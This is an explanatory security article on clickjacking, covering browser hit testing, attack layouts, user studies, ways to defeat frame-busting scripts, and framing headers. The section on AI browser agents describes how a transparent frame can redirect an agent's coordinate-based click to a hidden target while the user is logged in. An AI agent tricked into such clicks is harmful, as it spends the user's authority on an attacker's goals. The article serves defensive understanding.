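# Clickjacking defenses and AI agents that click by screen coordinates

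## What is clickjacking, and how does a browser decide what a click hits?

Clickjacking, or UI redressing, tricks someone into clicking a different control from the one they believe they are clicking. Typically, an attacker builds a web page with a harmless-looking element (the decoy), such as a button that starts a game, and arranges for the click to land on a real control belonging to another site (the target), such as a payment button, a "delete all" link, or a request for webcam access. The attacker doesn't need a password or have to break into the other site, because the victim does the clicking in their own browser while logged in.

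Clickjacking is possible because web pages can contain other web pages. A frame (the HTML element iframe) is a rectangle in one page where the browser displays another page, often from a different company. Maps, video players, adverts and "Like" buttons are commonly embedded this way. Browsers keep the two pages apart by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port that identifies where a page came from. A script from one origin cannot read the contents of a frame from another origin or press its buttons. However, the outer page controls the frame's position, size and transparency, and what lies on top of it. Michal Zalewski, then working on the problem with colleagues at Google, described an example of the attack in a message to a web standards mailing list (Zalewski, 2008). A page in domain A frames an application in domain B, covers everything except one button, and gives a misleading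 account of what that button does.

After a site checks a user's password, it gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request so that the site recognizes the session. Browsers traditionally sent cookies with requests for framed pages too, so the frame showed the victim's own account with working buttons. Sites can now mark a cookie so that browsers withhold it from frames on other sites, which leaves the attacker with a logged-out page. In a Waterken essay from October 2008, *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, Tyler Close classed this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own authority on an attacker's behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's account of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing log. A user who gave the log's name as the output file could make the compiler overwrite the bills.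 In Close's comparison, the browser holds the user's authority while also following layout instructions from whatever site the user visits, and nothing in a request shows whether the user or the attacker intended it.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is an older attack that exploits the same weakness by having the attacker's page make the browser send the harmful request directly. Sites defend against CSRF by putting an unguessable token in their genuine forms and refusing any request that lacks it. The token doesn't stop clickjacking, because the victim submits the genuine form, including its token, inside the frame. Robert Hansen, one of the two researchers who named clickjacking, explained in *Clickjacking details* (2008) that they needed a new word because CSRF did not fit.

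Close thought the display tricks were a distraction. He proposed putting the secret in the page's address, so that an attacker could not load the page into a frame. Hansen agreed that a cross-domain attacker has to know the page's address, as well as where to click. Close seems right about the source of the damage, but his remedy would require every site to give up stable addresses for pages with sensitive buttons. The defenses that the web adopted target framing and display instead.

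### How drawing and clicking come apart

A browser draws a page from back to front, so elements in front cover those behind them. To find which element should receive a click, it searches from front to back, a procedure called hit testing. In outline, the browser checks the elements at the click's position, starting with the frontmost, and picks the first one that the page hasn't exempted from clicks. If that element is a frame, the browser converts the position into the framed page's coordinates and repeats the search inside the frame.

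Three properties in CSS, the language in which pages specify their appearance, let an attacker separate what the user sees from what hit testing selects. The z-index property sets the stacking order of overlapping elements. The opacity property sets how transparent an element is. At zero opacity, the element is invisible but keeps its place in the stack and still receives clicks. The declaration pointer-events: none leaves an element visible but removes it from hit testing. Hiding an element with display: none removes it from both the screen and hit testing, so it is useless for this purpose. The browser never checks whether a person could see the element it selects. According to a page hosted by W3C, the consortium behind many web standards, a transparent window registers the click because it is the topmost content at that moment.

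In the best-known layout, the attacker wraps the frame containing the target in a container with zero opacity and places a visible decoy underneath it, with a lower z-index. The victim sees only the decoy, but the click goes to the frame.

An attacker can get the same result by putting the decoy on top. The decoy is opaque and completely covers the target, but it has the CSS property `pointer-events: none`, so the browser sends the click to the frame below. Because nothing is transparent, software that looks only for low-opacity frames would miss the attack.

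An attacker can also place a transparent element over a legitimate, visible control, so that a click meant for the control lands on the attacker's element. The legitimate site receives no click, so this layout does not by itself let the attacker use the victim's authority there. However, the attacker gets a real click inside their own page, which browsers accept as permission for actions such as opening a new window, and the victim wrongly believes that they have pressed "Cancel" or "Save".

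Some arithmetic shows how an attacker lines the pieces up. Suppose the decoy is centered at (640, 420) in the attacker's page, counting pixels from the top left corner, and the target is centered at (910, 1130) within its own page. A frame whose top left corner sits at (a, b) shows the point (u, v) of the framed page at (a + u, b + v). The attacker wants the target to appear at the decoy's position, so:

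a = 640 − 910 = −270

b = 420 − 1130 = −710

The frame's corner therefore goes at (−270, −710), beyond the left and top edges of the window. If the frame is 1,200 pixels wide and 1,500 tall, it still covers the window from the left edge to x = 930 and from the top to y = 790, which includes the decoy. Page layouts change to fit the available space, so the attacker fixes the frame's width to keep the target at a known place.

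When a click arrives at (640, 420), hit testing finds the transparent frame in front, subtracts the frame's corner from the position, and continues inside the framed page at (640 + 270, 420 + 710), or (910, 1130), where the target is. (This assumes that neither page has scrolled and that the frame has no border or scaling. Any of these would change the arithmetic but not the method.) The aim doesn't have to be exact, because a target 120 pixels wide and 40 tall receives any click between x = 580 and 700 and between y = 400 and 440.

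The browser uses only a click's position to decide what the click hits. The input event doesn't record what its sender saw or intended, so the result is the same whether the click comes from a mouse, a finger on a touchscreen, a remote-control program or an AI agent.

### A bug report and a name

In June 2002, Jesse Ruderman warned in a Mozilla browser bug report, *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, that a page could show another site in a frame and add things to it, because framed pages had transparent backgrounds unless they specified otherwise. The developer in charge of the bug replied that anyone could already place elements in front of a frame, and that users must not trust framed content on an untrusted site. Ruderman answered that a click in a framed Amazon page "*does* do something involving my Amazon login", possibly buying a book or sending money to another site.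 He suggested that a partly covered frame should turn gray and stop responding to clicks.

The developer objected because many sites had menus that dropped down over adverts in frames, and he did not want to break those sites. Ruderman later found that the Amazon donation box he had in mind was an image, not a frame. The attack Ruderman described was also milder than the later one, since a see-through background leaves the framed page's own text and buttons visible. The developer remarked that elements covering a frame intercept mouse events, while elements under a frame never receive them, and he concluded that the covering elements were more dangerous. The attack that became famous instead places a decoy under the frame, so the frame receives the click meant for the decoy. Mozilla closed the report without a fix.

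The term "clickjacking" dates from 2008. In an interview that October, CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), Grossman said that he and Hansen had discovered the technique about a year and a half earlier. They planned to present it at a security conference in New York in September, and learned from Adobe that one of their demonstrations used an unknown flaw in an Adobe product. SC Magazine's *Clickjacking exploits enable hackers to hijack webcams* reported that the pair had built an exploit against Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in for video and games, and held back their announcement for Adobe's sake.

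The first demonstration the public saw came from the Israeli researcher Guy Aharonovsky, who published *Malicious camera spying using ClickJacking* (2008) on October 7. It included a small browser game whose player unknowingly gave a website access to the webcam and microphone. Some clicks were ordinary moves in the game, but whenever Aharonovsky needed a click on the Flash settings page, a change in z-index moved the game's content behind the frame, leaving the invisible target on top. Adobe then let Hansen and Grossman speak publicly, according to IT Business' *How hackers can turn on your Webcam and microphone*, and Hansen posted a list of a dozen variants the same day.

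### What has to hold for a click to mean what it seems to mean

Some years after Hansen listed these tricks, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) became the first to sort such tricks by what they take away from the user, in *Clickjacking*, a paper for the USENIX Security Symposium. They say a genuine click requires three conditions. Target display integrity means that the user can fully see and recognize the target before acting. Pointer integrity means that the cursor on the screen accurately shows where the click will land. Temporal integrity means that the user has had enough time to take in what is on the screen.

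The layouts with a hidden target break the display condition, and so do some that hide only the context. An attacker can cover the recipient and the amount in a PayPal checkout frame while leaving the "Pay" button visible, or crop the frame until only the button remains. To break the pointer condition, an attacker hides the real cursor and draws a false one some distance away. To break the time condition, an attacker swaps the target in just before an expected click, too late for the victim to stop, since people typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen. These conditions don't cover plain persuasion. If a page surrounds a fully visible "Like" button with pictures from a charity, the victim misunderstands the button but does mean to click it.

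Huang and colleagues tested three attacks on people in February 2012, using harmless replicas of the buttons. They recruited 3,521 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and assigned them at random to 27 groups. Participants received 25 cents for an "interactive task" of about a minute on a website with no visible link to a research institution. The researchers then dropped 370 people who had taken part before and 1,087 whose Facebook login they could not confirm (some of the tests required one), leaving 2,064.

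The test of the pointer condition played a loud video advert with a "skip this ad" link. As the participant moved the mouse, a false cursor drifted away from the hidden real one, so a click that seemed to be on the link landed on the "Allow" button of a webcam dialog in the corner. The attack tricked 31 of 72 people (43%). In a control group with a working link and no trick, 4 of 68 pressed "Allow" anyway, apparently out of curiosity. The 43% may well understate the danger, since only about half of the control group tried to skip the advert. If the same share tried under attack, about 84% of those who tried were tricked. When the experimenters stopped the page from hiding the real cursor, the false one still tricked 12 of 72.

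In the time condition, the experimenters asked people to double-click a decoy. After the first click, a pop-up window appeared under the cursor, asking for access to the participant's Google account, and the second click landed on its "Allow" button. This worked on 43 of 90 people. Many of the others escaped by luck, because the pop-up took more than half a second to appear for 31 of the 46 who timed out. In another group, the experimenters ignored clicks until the button had been fully visible for a quarter of a second. The attack then worked on only 2 of 91 people, which is good evidence that it had succeeded because people had too little time to react.

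The third experiment produced the highest attack success rate, 98%, but that figure tells us little about clickjacking. Participants played a game of clicking buttons as fast as possible for a chance at a $100 prize, and at some point a Facebook "Like" button replaced a game button. With a false cursor and careful timing, 83 of 84 people clicked it, but so did 83 of 84 in a group where the "Like" button simply appeared in plain view as the next target. The 98% therefore reflects how thoroughly a fast game can train people to click anything. The paper acknowledges this problem. Its logs showed people hovering around the button for seconds before choosing to click, so the paper also reports a count of only the clicks made the first time the cursor entered the button. By that count, the attack with the false cursor succeeded against 78 of 84 people, and a combination of measures from InContext,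 the browser defense the paper proposes, reduced that to 3 of 73.

These experiments tested misleading cursors and targets that appear too late for the user to react. None used a transparent frame, so they provide no success rate for the classic layout, where the target is invisible throughout. People would probably do badly against it, since there is nothing to notice. The two attacks that Huang and colleagues knew had spread widely among real users, one on Twitter and one on Facebook's "Like" button, both hid the target. The participants were also mostly under 35 and had a reason to finish quickly, so the exact percentages may not apply to someone looking at their bank account.

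### When the click comes from an agent

An AI agent that operates a browser works in a loop. The model controls the browser only through ordinary software called the harness, which takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model replies with an action, such as a click at (640, 420). If the harness shrank the screenshot before sending it, it scales the coordinates back up. The harness then issues an input event at that position, through the operating system or the browser's automation interface, and takes a new screenshot to start the loop again.

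When such an agent visits the page from the worked example, its screenshot shows the decoy but not the frame above it. The model correctly identifies and locates the decoy, the harness clicks there, and the browser delivers the click to the target. A model with sharper vision would do no better, because the page's pixels are identical to those of an innocent page with the same button. If the agent runs in a browser where the user is logged in, the user's cookies go along with the click.

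The three conditions affect an agent somewhat differently than a person. Hidden targets are at least as much of a problem for an agent. A false cursor should matter less, because the agent specifies a position instead of steering a pointer by eye, although a model that uses the drawn cursor to check its aim could still be misled. Timing remains a weakness because the page can change between the screenshot and the click chosen from it (the observation-to-action gap), and this gap is commonly longer than a human's reaction time.

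The clicks described above are coordinate clicks, which the agent specifies as screen positions. Some agents instead use element-bound clicks. The harness gives the model a list of the page's elements, taken from the page's code or from the description that browsers prepare for screen readers, and the model picks one, such as "button 14". The harness may then activate that element directly, without a hit test, so a click on the decoy reaches the decoy whatever lies above it. Or it may look up the element's position and send a mouse event there, in which case the browser does a hit test and the transparent frame still receives the click.

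Element-bound clicks need access to the page's structure, which a harness does not have when it works through a remote desktop or when a program draws its own buttons as a picture. The list of elements may also include some that no user can see, with labels that the attacker wrote. A coordinate click works on anything that appears on a screen, but the browser decides which element receives it.

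## Why did frame-busting scripts fail?

The web's first common defense against clickjacking was a few lines of JavaScript that a site put in its own pages. A frame-busting script checks whether its page is inside a frame and, if so, tries to break out. A typical one has a test and a response:

```
if (top.location != location)
  top.location = self.location;
```

Here `self` is the window or frame that holds the page, and `top` is the outermost window of the browser tab. When a user opens the page normally, these are the same window and the script does nothing. If another site has framed the page, they differ, and the script sends the whole tab to the framed page's address, replacing the attacker's page and its decoy. This works because browsers traditionally let a framed page navigate the top window, even across origins.

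A frame-busting script works only if the browser runs it and then carries out the redirect. If either step fails, the page stays in the frame with all its buttons working. The attacker wrote the outer page and so has many chances to interfere.

In *Busting Frame Busting* (2010), Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues looked for these scripts on the 500 sites that Alexa, a web traffic company, ranked as most visited, and on the sites of the top US banks. They loaded pages into frames in an emulated browser and paused at any code that responded to the framing. They did some of the search by hand because many sites compressed their code and many protected only a login or password-reset page. They found frame busting on 14% of the 500 sites, 37% of the top 100 and six of the top ten. The scripts averaged 3.5 lines, and the longest had more than 25.

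The researchers found a way around every script in the survey, so none of the sites could rely on theirs. Rydstedt told eWEEK that finding the scripts had been harder than breaking them. Some of the methods were already public, and some worked only in particular browsers, so a single method would not necessarily have worked on every site.

### Cancelling the redirect

A web page can register code to run when the browser is about to leave it, which online editors use to warn people about unsaved work. An attacker can use the same feature to show a prompt when the framed page's script tries to redirect the browser. In the example from Rydstedt and colleagues, the prompt reads "Do you want to exit PayPal?" A user who came to use PayPal will probably choose to stay, which cancels the redirect and leaves the page in the attacker's frame.

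Another version needs no answer from the user. As the redirect begins, the attacker's code repeatedly sends the browser to an address whose server replies with status 204, "No Content". The new request replaces the redirect, and the 204 reply leaves the browser on the attacker's page. This worked in most browsers of the time.

Some scripts failed because they tried to redirect the parent, the page immediately outside the frame, instead of the top window. With a single frame, the two are the same. But if an attacker put the target's page in a frame within another frame, the parent was the attacker's inner page, and browsers blocked the framed page from redirecting it under a security rule about which frames may navigate which others. This trick worked in all five browsers tested, but it threatened few sites because only two of the responses listed in the survey addressed the parent.

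In Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 4, an attacker could also redefine the variable `location` in the outer page. Any attempt by the framed page to read or change the top window's location then produced an error.

### Keeping the script from running

Stopping the frame-busting script altogether is more thorough, and browsers provided several ways to do it, including a security feature meant to block cross-site scripting (XSS). In XSS, an attacker gets their own script to run in another site's page, for example by putting it in a link's address in the hope that the site will copy it into the page. Internet Explorer 8 and Chrome had filters that checked for this by comparing scripts in the page with the requested address. They disabled any script that matched, since it had presumably come from the address.

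An attacker can use a filter against frame busting by adding a piece of the site's own frame-busting script to the address of the framed page. The filter matches that text to the script in the page and disables the script. Internet Explorer disabled all the scripts written directly into the page, which could break some of the page's functions. Chrome disabled only the matching block, and Rydstedt and colleagues considered the attack more effective there because the rest of the page kept working. Twitter was also vulnerable, although Rydstedt said it had the best defense in the study, with a series of backup checks.

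Browsers also let a page turn off scripts in a frame so that it can display untrusted content more safely. Jackson pointed out in 2005 that Internet Explorer's version of this feature defeats frame busting. That version was of limited use for clickjacking because the browser also withheld cookies from the frame, so the victim appeared logged out. HTML5's sandbox attribute can also turn off scripts in a frame, but Chrome, the first browser to implement it, still sent the cookies, so an attacker got a logged-in page with no frame busting. Firefox and Internet Explorer 8 had a similar weakness in design mode, a setting that makes a page editable and turns off scripts in it and in its frames.

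An attacker can also set the sandbox to allow scripts but forbid the framed page from navigating the top window. The redirect then fails, but the page otherwise works, including its check for framing.

### Faulty exceptions

Some sites let certain other pages frame them. Their scripts typically decided which pages to allow by checking the referrer, the address of the page the browser had come from. Rydstedt and colleagues found several that checked it badly. A large retailer's script looked for "walmart.com" anywhere in the referrer, so an attacker could use a domain such as walmart.com.badgy.com. The New York Times script used a pattern that could match in the middle of an address, so an attacker could pass the check by including the newspaper's address as a parameter in their own. USBank's script accepted any domain containing "usbank", which included the Norwegian State House Bank's husbanken.no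 and the Bank of Moscow's rusbank.org.

A better pattern would fix these mistakes, but the referrer can also be missing. Proxies often remove it, and browsers did not send it from an encrypted page to an unencrypted one. The retailer's script broke out of the frame only if a referrer was present and looked wrong, so any site could frame the page when the referrer was missing.

A site that lets a partner frame its pages relies on the partner's frame busting as well as its own. MySpace's script deliberately allowed Google's image search to frame profiles, but image search did nothing to stop other sites from framing it. An attacker could frame an image search that in turn framed a profile. The referrer would then be Google, so no pattern in MySpace's script could distinguish the attack from a permitted image search.

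Among the surveyed sites with frame busting, the researchers found only one that also used it on its mobile site. Mobile sites usually opened in desktop browsers too, and many shared a login with the main site, so an attacker could frame the mobile version instead. Twitter's backup checks did not prevent this because its mobile site had no frame busting.

When another site framed a Facebook profile page, Facebook's script covered the page with a half-transparent dark layer and redirected the tab only if someone clicked the layer. Ruderman had suggested something similar for browsers in 2002. The layer started at the left edge of the page and was 9,999 pixels wide. Facebook centered its content, so in a frame 21,800 pixels wide, the middle of the profile was 10,900 pixels from the left, beyond the end of the layer. An attacker could scroll there to show a normal profile with working buttons.

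### Starting from a hidden page

Nearly all of these scripts started with a visible, working page and then had to act to protect it. Security engineers say that such a defense fails open, meaning that if anything goes wrong, the page remains available without protection. A defense that fails closed starts in the safe state and grants access only after a check succeeds.

Rydstedt and colleagues proposed a script that fails closed. The page's style rules hide everything with `display: none`. The script then compares `self` with `top` and reveals the page only if they are the same. If they differ, it tries the usual redirect, but the page stays hidden even if the redirect fails.

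Hiding the page by default, and having the script reveal it only when it is the top window, deals with most of the attacks. The page stays hidden if a filter or sandbox disables the script, or if the attacker cancels the redirect. Adding more frames doesn't help the attacker, because a page inside any number of frames is still not the top window. Hit testing also skips elements hidden this way, so a click in the blank frame can't reach a button.

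Failing closed also makes mistakes easier to notice. A code-review page from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, contains a similar script with a wrong capital letter in the command that finds the hiding rule. JavaScript is case-sensitive, so the command would fail and any site using the script would show every visitor a blank page. Its developers would find out within minutes. A comparable error in an ordinary frame-busting script would leave the site unprotected but looking normal, perhaps for years.

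With the new script, people who browse with scripts turned off see a blank page even when nobody has framed it. Rydstedt and colleagues suggested hiding the page's parts individually instead, so that these visitors could see a message explaining the problem, but advised against leaving any more of the page usable. The web developer Simon Willison recommended the paper in a short notice, *Busting frame busting*. He expected the new script to be more effective but regretted that it had to blank out the whole page. The researchers found no significant delay when they added the script to a handful of heavy pages.

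The researchers meant their script as a stopgap. They did not claim it was secure, and warned that it might already be vulnerable to attacks they didn't know about. According to Dark Reading's *Anti-Clickjacking Defenses 'Busted' In Top Websites*, only three of the surveyed sites used X-Frame-Options, a new header that tells the browser not to frame a page, and the researchers considered its wider adoption the best long-term solution.

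### Browsers stop allowing the redirect

Since then, browsers have restricted the redirect itself. A bank's page could use it to escape an attacker's frame, but a malicious advert in a frame could also use it to send the reader to another site. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Chapin, August 2016) proposed that Chrome block a framed page from redirecting the top window to another origin unless the framed page was responding to a user's action, such as a click. Chapin estimated that this would affect about 4 in every million page loads.

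That figure is a poor measure of the risk to old frame-busting scripts, as Chapin acknowledged. A protective script does nothing until someone frames its page, so counting redirects does not show how many sites depend on one. John Mellor, another participant in the discussion, warned that the change could expose old sites to clickjacking and suggested that Chrome fail closed by unloading the framed page whenever it blocked such a redirect. Chapin added this to his draft.

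The draft also broke legitimate sites. An Indian payment service, for example, collected card details in a frame and then redirected the customer to a bank's authentication page. Because the service contacted its server before redirecting, Chrome no longer treated the redirect as a response to the customer's click. Chapin relaxed the rule to allow the redirect if the user had ever interacted with the frame (*Reenable framebusting deprecation*). By the time the Chromium Blog (2017) announced the protection, the plan was to show a notification bar instead of redirecting.

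Safari has a similar rule. A commenter on ohseungju5's bug report *Prevent cross-origin iframe from "redirecting" top window like we do popups* found that Safari blocked the redirect and showed only a message in the developer console. Firefox followed much later. In *Intent to ship*, Dauer (2025) planned to turn on the block by default from Firefox 144, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) described it as protection against malicious adverts.

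If a browser blocks the redirect and leaves the frame in place, an ordinary frame-busting script can detect the frame but can't escape it, so the attacker no longer needs the tricks from 2010. The hide-by-default script still protects the page because it keeps the page hidden when the redirect fails, but the user sees an empty frame instead of the real site. A layer like Facebook's could still redirect the tab, since clicking the layer provides the interaction that browsers require.

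Frame-busting scripts survive mainly as a backup for browsers too old to understand the framing headers, and OWASP presents its version this way. Copies have also spread through website software. The WordPress plugin *Browser Frame Breaking Script* adds OWASP's script alongside the header, and deekayen, in *Try frame breaking code recommended by OWASP*, added it to a module for Drupal, another system for building websites.

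### Does it matter who clicks?

A frame-busting script normally runs as the page loads, before anyone has clicked. It compares two windows, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI agent is using the browser. A script that fails for a person should also fail for an agent, and neither should be able to click a page that stays hidden. This is an inference from how the scripts work, as none of these sources tested them with agents. Browser tests published by Chromium (2024) support part of it. In those tests, a framed page can't redirect the tab to another origin without user activation, the browser's term for a click or similar input. There has usually been no such input when the page loads, whether a person or an agent is in control.

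The prompt about leaving PayPal is an exception, because the attack depends on the answer. With an agent, the answer would come from the model or from a default setting in the harness, and it might differ from a person's.

Browser settings could also affect whether frame-busting worked. maltejur reports in *WPTs for framebusting fail in WPT repo* that Firefox blocked redirects only while pop-up blocking was on, and that automated builds of Firefox generally turn it off. An agent using such a build could therefore escape from a frame in which an ordinary user would remain. This protection would be accidental, and a patch maltejur proposed in *Make framebusting pref independent of pop-up blocking* would separate the two settings.

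## How do X-Frame-Options and frame-ancestors stop a page from being framed?

Attackers had many chances to interfere with frame-busting scripts because the scripts ran inside a page that the attacker had already framed. With X-Frame-Options or frame-ancestors, the site specifies in its response who may frame the page, and the browser enforces this before it displays the page.

X-Frame-Options and frame-ancestors are both settings in HTTP headers, the lines of information a server sends before a page's contents. Microsoft introduced X-Frame-Options in Internet Explorer 8 in 2009, and the other major browsers soon adopted it. The frame-ancestors directive, or rule, followed in 2014 as part of Content Security Policy (CSP), a header originally meant to limit the damage from scripts that attackers inject into a page.

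### What the browser does with a protected page

Suppose a page on evil.example contains a transparent frame with the address bank.example/pay. The browser requests the payment page in the usual way, and the bank's server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html
X-Frame-Options: DENY

(the payment page)
```

The headers arrive before the page's content, so the browser can read the site's rule before building the page. It checks whether the page is loading in a frame. If the user had opened bank.example in its own tab, the rule would not apply. Here the page is loading in a frame and the header's value is DENY, so the browser discards the response. The frame then contains no payment button, and a click at the decoy's position cannot land on anything from the bank.

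The source code of Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, follows this order. Its *ancestor throttle* lets a page load in the main window unchecked, apart from one special case. For a framed page, it checks frame-ancestors only on the final response, not on redirects. It skips downloads and empty replies because the browser would not display them.

Browsers differ in what they show in place of a blocked page. *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options* (Ross and Gondrom, 2013), which first documented the header's behavior, recommended a substitute page that names the blocked site and perhaps offers to open it in a new window. According to Microsoft's *Combating ClickJacking With X-Frame-Options*, Chrome, Firefox and Safari showed an empty frame.

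The tricks that defeated frame busting don't work against these headers, because there is no script to disable or redirect to cancel, and the outer page can't alter the headers of a reply from another origin. However, the browser reads the headers only after it has sent the request. Blocking the display can't prevent an action that the site performs as soon as it receives the request, so sites still need their defenses against cross-site request forgery.

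A site also has to send the header with every page that needs it. Browsers ignore X-Frame-Options if a developer puts it in a meta tag, an element in the page's code that can stand in for some headers. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac reports 5,564 such tags, almost 600 more than the year before. Browsers also ignore frame-ancestors in a meta tag, as a contributor to a Mozilla bug report pointed out by quoting the CSP specification.

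### DENY, SAMEORIGIN and lists of allowed sites

X-Frame-Options has two values that still work. DENY forbids all framing, even by the site's own pages. SAMEORIGIN allows framing by pages from the same origin, which suits a site that frames its own pages.

The third value, ALLOW-FROM, was supposed to let a site name one outside origin that could frame the page. Ross and Gondrom noted that not all browsers supported it. Browsers now ignore it. Because it accepted only one origin and no wildcards, a site with several partners had to work out which one was requesting the page and write a different header for each.

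In CSP, the equivalent rule can hold a list:

```
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'self'
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'self' https://partner.example
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors https://*.partner.example
```

The first line corresponds to DENY and the second to SAMEORIGIN. The third line also allows a named partner to frame the page, and the fourth allows all of a partner's subdomains to do so. The quotation marks around `'none'` and `'self'` are part of the syntax.

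Many CSP directives take their value from a general one called default-src if the site leaves them out, but frame-ancestors does not. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* page warns that the strict-looking policy `default-src 'none'` still lets anyone embed the page.

CSP also has a reporting mechanism, which a site can use to learn that someone tried to frame its pages. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) describes the mechanism as a way for developers to detect flaws that attackers are exploiting.

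### Why the browser must check every ancestor

A framed page can itself contain frames, so a page may have several ancestors, from the page that frames it directly up to the top-level page in the tab. SAMEORIGIN is ambiguous when there are several ancestors because it is unclear which of them must share the framed page's origin.

Suppose shop.example/pay sends SAMEORIGIN, and the shop's home page displays an advert in a frame from ads.example. Inside the advert, a malicious advertiser places a decoy and a transparent frame containing shop.example/pay. If the browser compares the payment page only with the outermost page, it displays the payment page because both are on shop.example. The attack then works, and the address bar shows the real shop.

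Checking only the direct parent, meaning the page that does the framing, would stop the advertiser but allow a different attack. Suppose the shop has a preview page that anyone may frame, and the preview page frames the payment page. An attacker on evil.example can frame the preview page and make that frame transparent. The payment page passes the check because its direct parent is on shop.example.

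| Pages, from outermost to innermost | Browser checks outermost page only | Browser checks direct parent only | Browser checks every ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop.example → ads.example → shop.example/pay | Displays the page | Blocks | Blocks |
| evil.example → shop.example/preview → shop.example/pay | Blocks | Displays the page | Blocks |

Early browsers enforced X-Frame-Options by checking only the outermost page. Ross and Gondrom warned developers that embedding untrusted content from other sites could leave their own pages open to clickjacking despite the header. Mozilla's *Bug 846978* refers to the same flaw in Firefox and cites a draft rule requiring every ancestor to have the same origin as the protected page.

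Under frame-ancestors, every page above the framed page has to match the list. If MySpace had listed only Google, attackers could not have reached its profiles through Google's image search, because the attacker's page at the top of the chain would have failed the check. Listing a partner still means trusting everything on the partner's origin, including any page where outsiders can post their own code.

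### Which header wins

If a response contains both X-Frame-Options and an enforced CSP with frame-ancestors, the browser applies frame-ancestors and ignores X-Frame-Options. This rule comes from the HTML Standard, which MDN's *X-Frame-Options header* page lists as the header's specification. A page that isn't in a frame passes the check automatically. A report-only CSP, which sites usually use for a trial run, doesn't override X-Frame-Options.

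When a page sends both headers, `frame-ancestors` applies even if `X-Frame-Options` is stricter. A page with `X-Frame-Options: DENY` and `frame-ancestors 'self'` can be framed by pages from its own origin, and with `frame-ancestors *` practically any site can frame it. A developer who adds a loose `frame-ancestors` policy to a page with a strict `X-Frame-Options` header therefore removes that header's protection in every current browser.

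The standard also covers repeated, conflicting and unrecognized values. If a site sends SAMEORIGIN twice, the browser treats it as one. If it sends both SAMEORIGIN and DENY, the browser blocks all framing, since the site evidently wanted some protection. But if the browser doesn't recognize the only value sent, it ignores that value and displays the page in the frame. The headers therefore fail closed only when the browser understands them. If the site misspells them or leaves them out, they fail open and the page can be framed.

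### How much protection depends on the browser

For years, browsers interpreted X-Frame-Options differently. *A Tale of Two Headers* (Calzavara, Roth and colleagues, 2020) ran more than 40 test cases on ten popular browsers and found six different ways of handling the headers. Only three of the ten supported ALLOW-FROM. Edge, Internet Explorer and Opera Mini could not parse a comma-separated list of values, so even `DENY, DENY` gave their users no protection. Edge, Internet Explorer and UC Browser were still vulnerable to attacks using nested frames.

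The researchers then built a program that predicted how each browser would treat a given set of headers. To collect real headers, they visited the 10,000 most popular sites on the Tranco list, a ranking made for research, and followed up to 500 links per site. They requested each address again, identifying as each browser in turn, in case the site's reply depended on the browser. Of 989,875 addresses, 37% returned a framing header. Removing duplicates within each origin left 17,613 distinct policies.

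Of these, 1,800 (10%) gave different protection in different browsers, and 1,151 of the 1,800 gave none at all in at least one. The inconsistent policies included 705 of the 714 that relied on CSP alone and 805 of the 1,484 that used both headers. Some of the differences were reasonable. Apple's iCloud, for instance, allowed a list of Apple subdomains through CSP and sent SAMEORIGIN for browsers that could not read the list, which made those browsers stricter than necessary. Others were mistakes. In 13 cases, the site's CSP allowed framing by any host, which canceled a stricter X-Frame-Options header.

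The 10% figure mostly reflects older browsers that did not support frame-ancestors. When Calzavara and colleagues excluded two of these, Internet Explorer and Opera Mini, the number of inconsistent policies fell from 1,800 to 289, or 1.6% of the total. Of those 289, 278 still left users of at least one modern browser unprotected, mainly because of ALLOW-FROM and comma-separated values. The study did not test whether anyone could exploit the gaps, since this would have required an account on every site and an understanding of what its buttons did.

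Consistent behavior across browsers doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Firefox dropped ALLOW-FROM during the study, and 322 of the 465 policies that used it had no CSP to fall back on. Now that browsers ignore the value, such pages behave the same in every browser, but any site can frame them. HTTP Archive's 2025 data still showed an ALLOW-FROM value naming a single shop platform in 0.28% of the X-Frame-Options headers on mobile pages.

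A larger test suggests that the remaining differences between browsers are small. For the 2025 paper *Head(er)s Up! Detecting Security Header Inconsistencies in Browsers*, Rautenstrauch, Nguyen and colleagues ran 177,146 tests on 16 security-related headers, about 40,000 of them on framing. Across 16 combinations of browser, version and operating system, 3.16% of all the tests gave different results. The researchers traced these differences to 42 causes, none of which was a browser checking only the outermost page.

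One of these bugs could leave a site unprotected without its developers noticing. Firefox used to remove spaces from anywhere in an X-Frame-Options value, so it accepted `SAME ORIGIN` as `SAMEORIGIN`. Chrome ignored the misspelled value and displayed the framed page. A developer who tested only in Firefox would have seen the protection work, while most visitors had none. The researchers knew of at least two sites with this mistake on their landing pages. Mozilla has since fixed Firefox, so a developer testing there now would see the failure.

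### How many sites send the headers

Most sites still don't forbid framing, at least on their home pages. Kopriva (2026), in *How has use of framing protection security headers changed*, checked the million most popular domains in 2023 and again in 2026. The share with X-Frame-Options or frame-ancestors rose from 14.4% to 29.7%, and the share with frame-ancestors rose from 1.9% to 7.1%. Among the top thousand domains, the share with either one fell from 27.1% to 23.1%. Kopriva suspects that the top thousand now includes more domains that serve data to other programs and have no real web pages. That seems more likely than large sites removing a working defense.

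Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, reported higher numbers for the same month. Of 819,002 sites that responded, 327,918 (40%) sent X-Frame-Options and 77,873 (9.5%) set frame-ancestors. Much of the gap between the surveys may come from how they counted. Helme followed redirects and left out sites that did not respond. As a share of the full million, the X-Frame-Options figure would be 33%. In 2025, HTTP Archive found X-Frame-Options on about 35% of a much larger collection of sites, with SAMEORIGIN in 72% of those headers and DENY in 25%.

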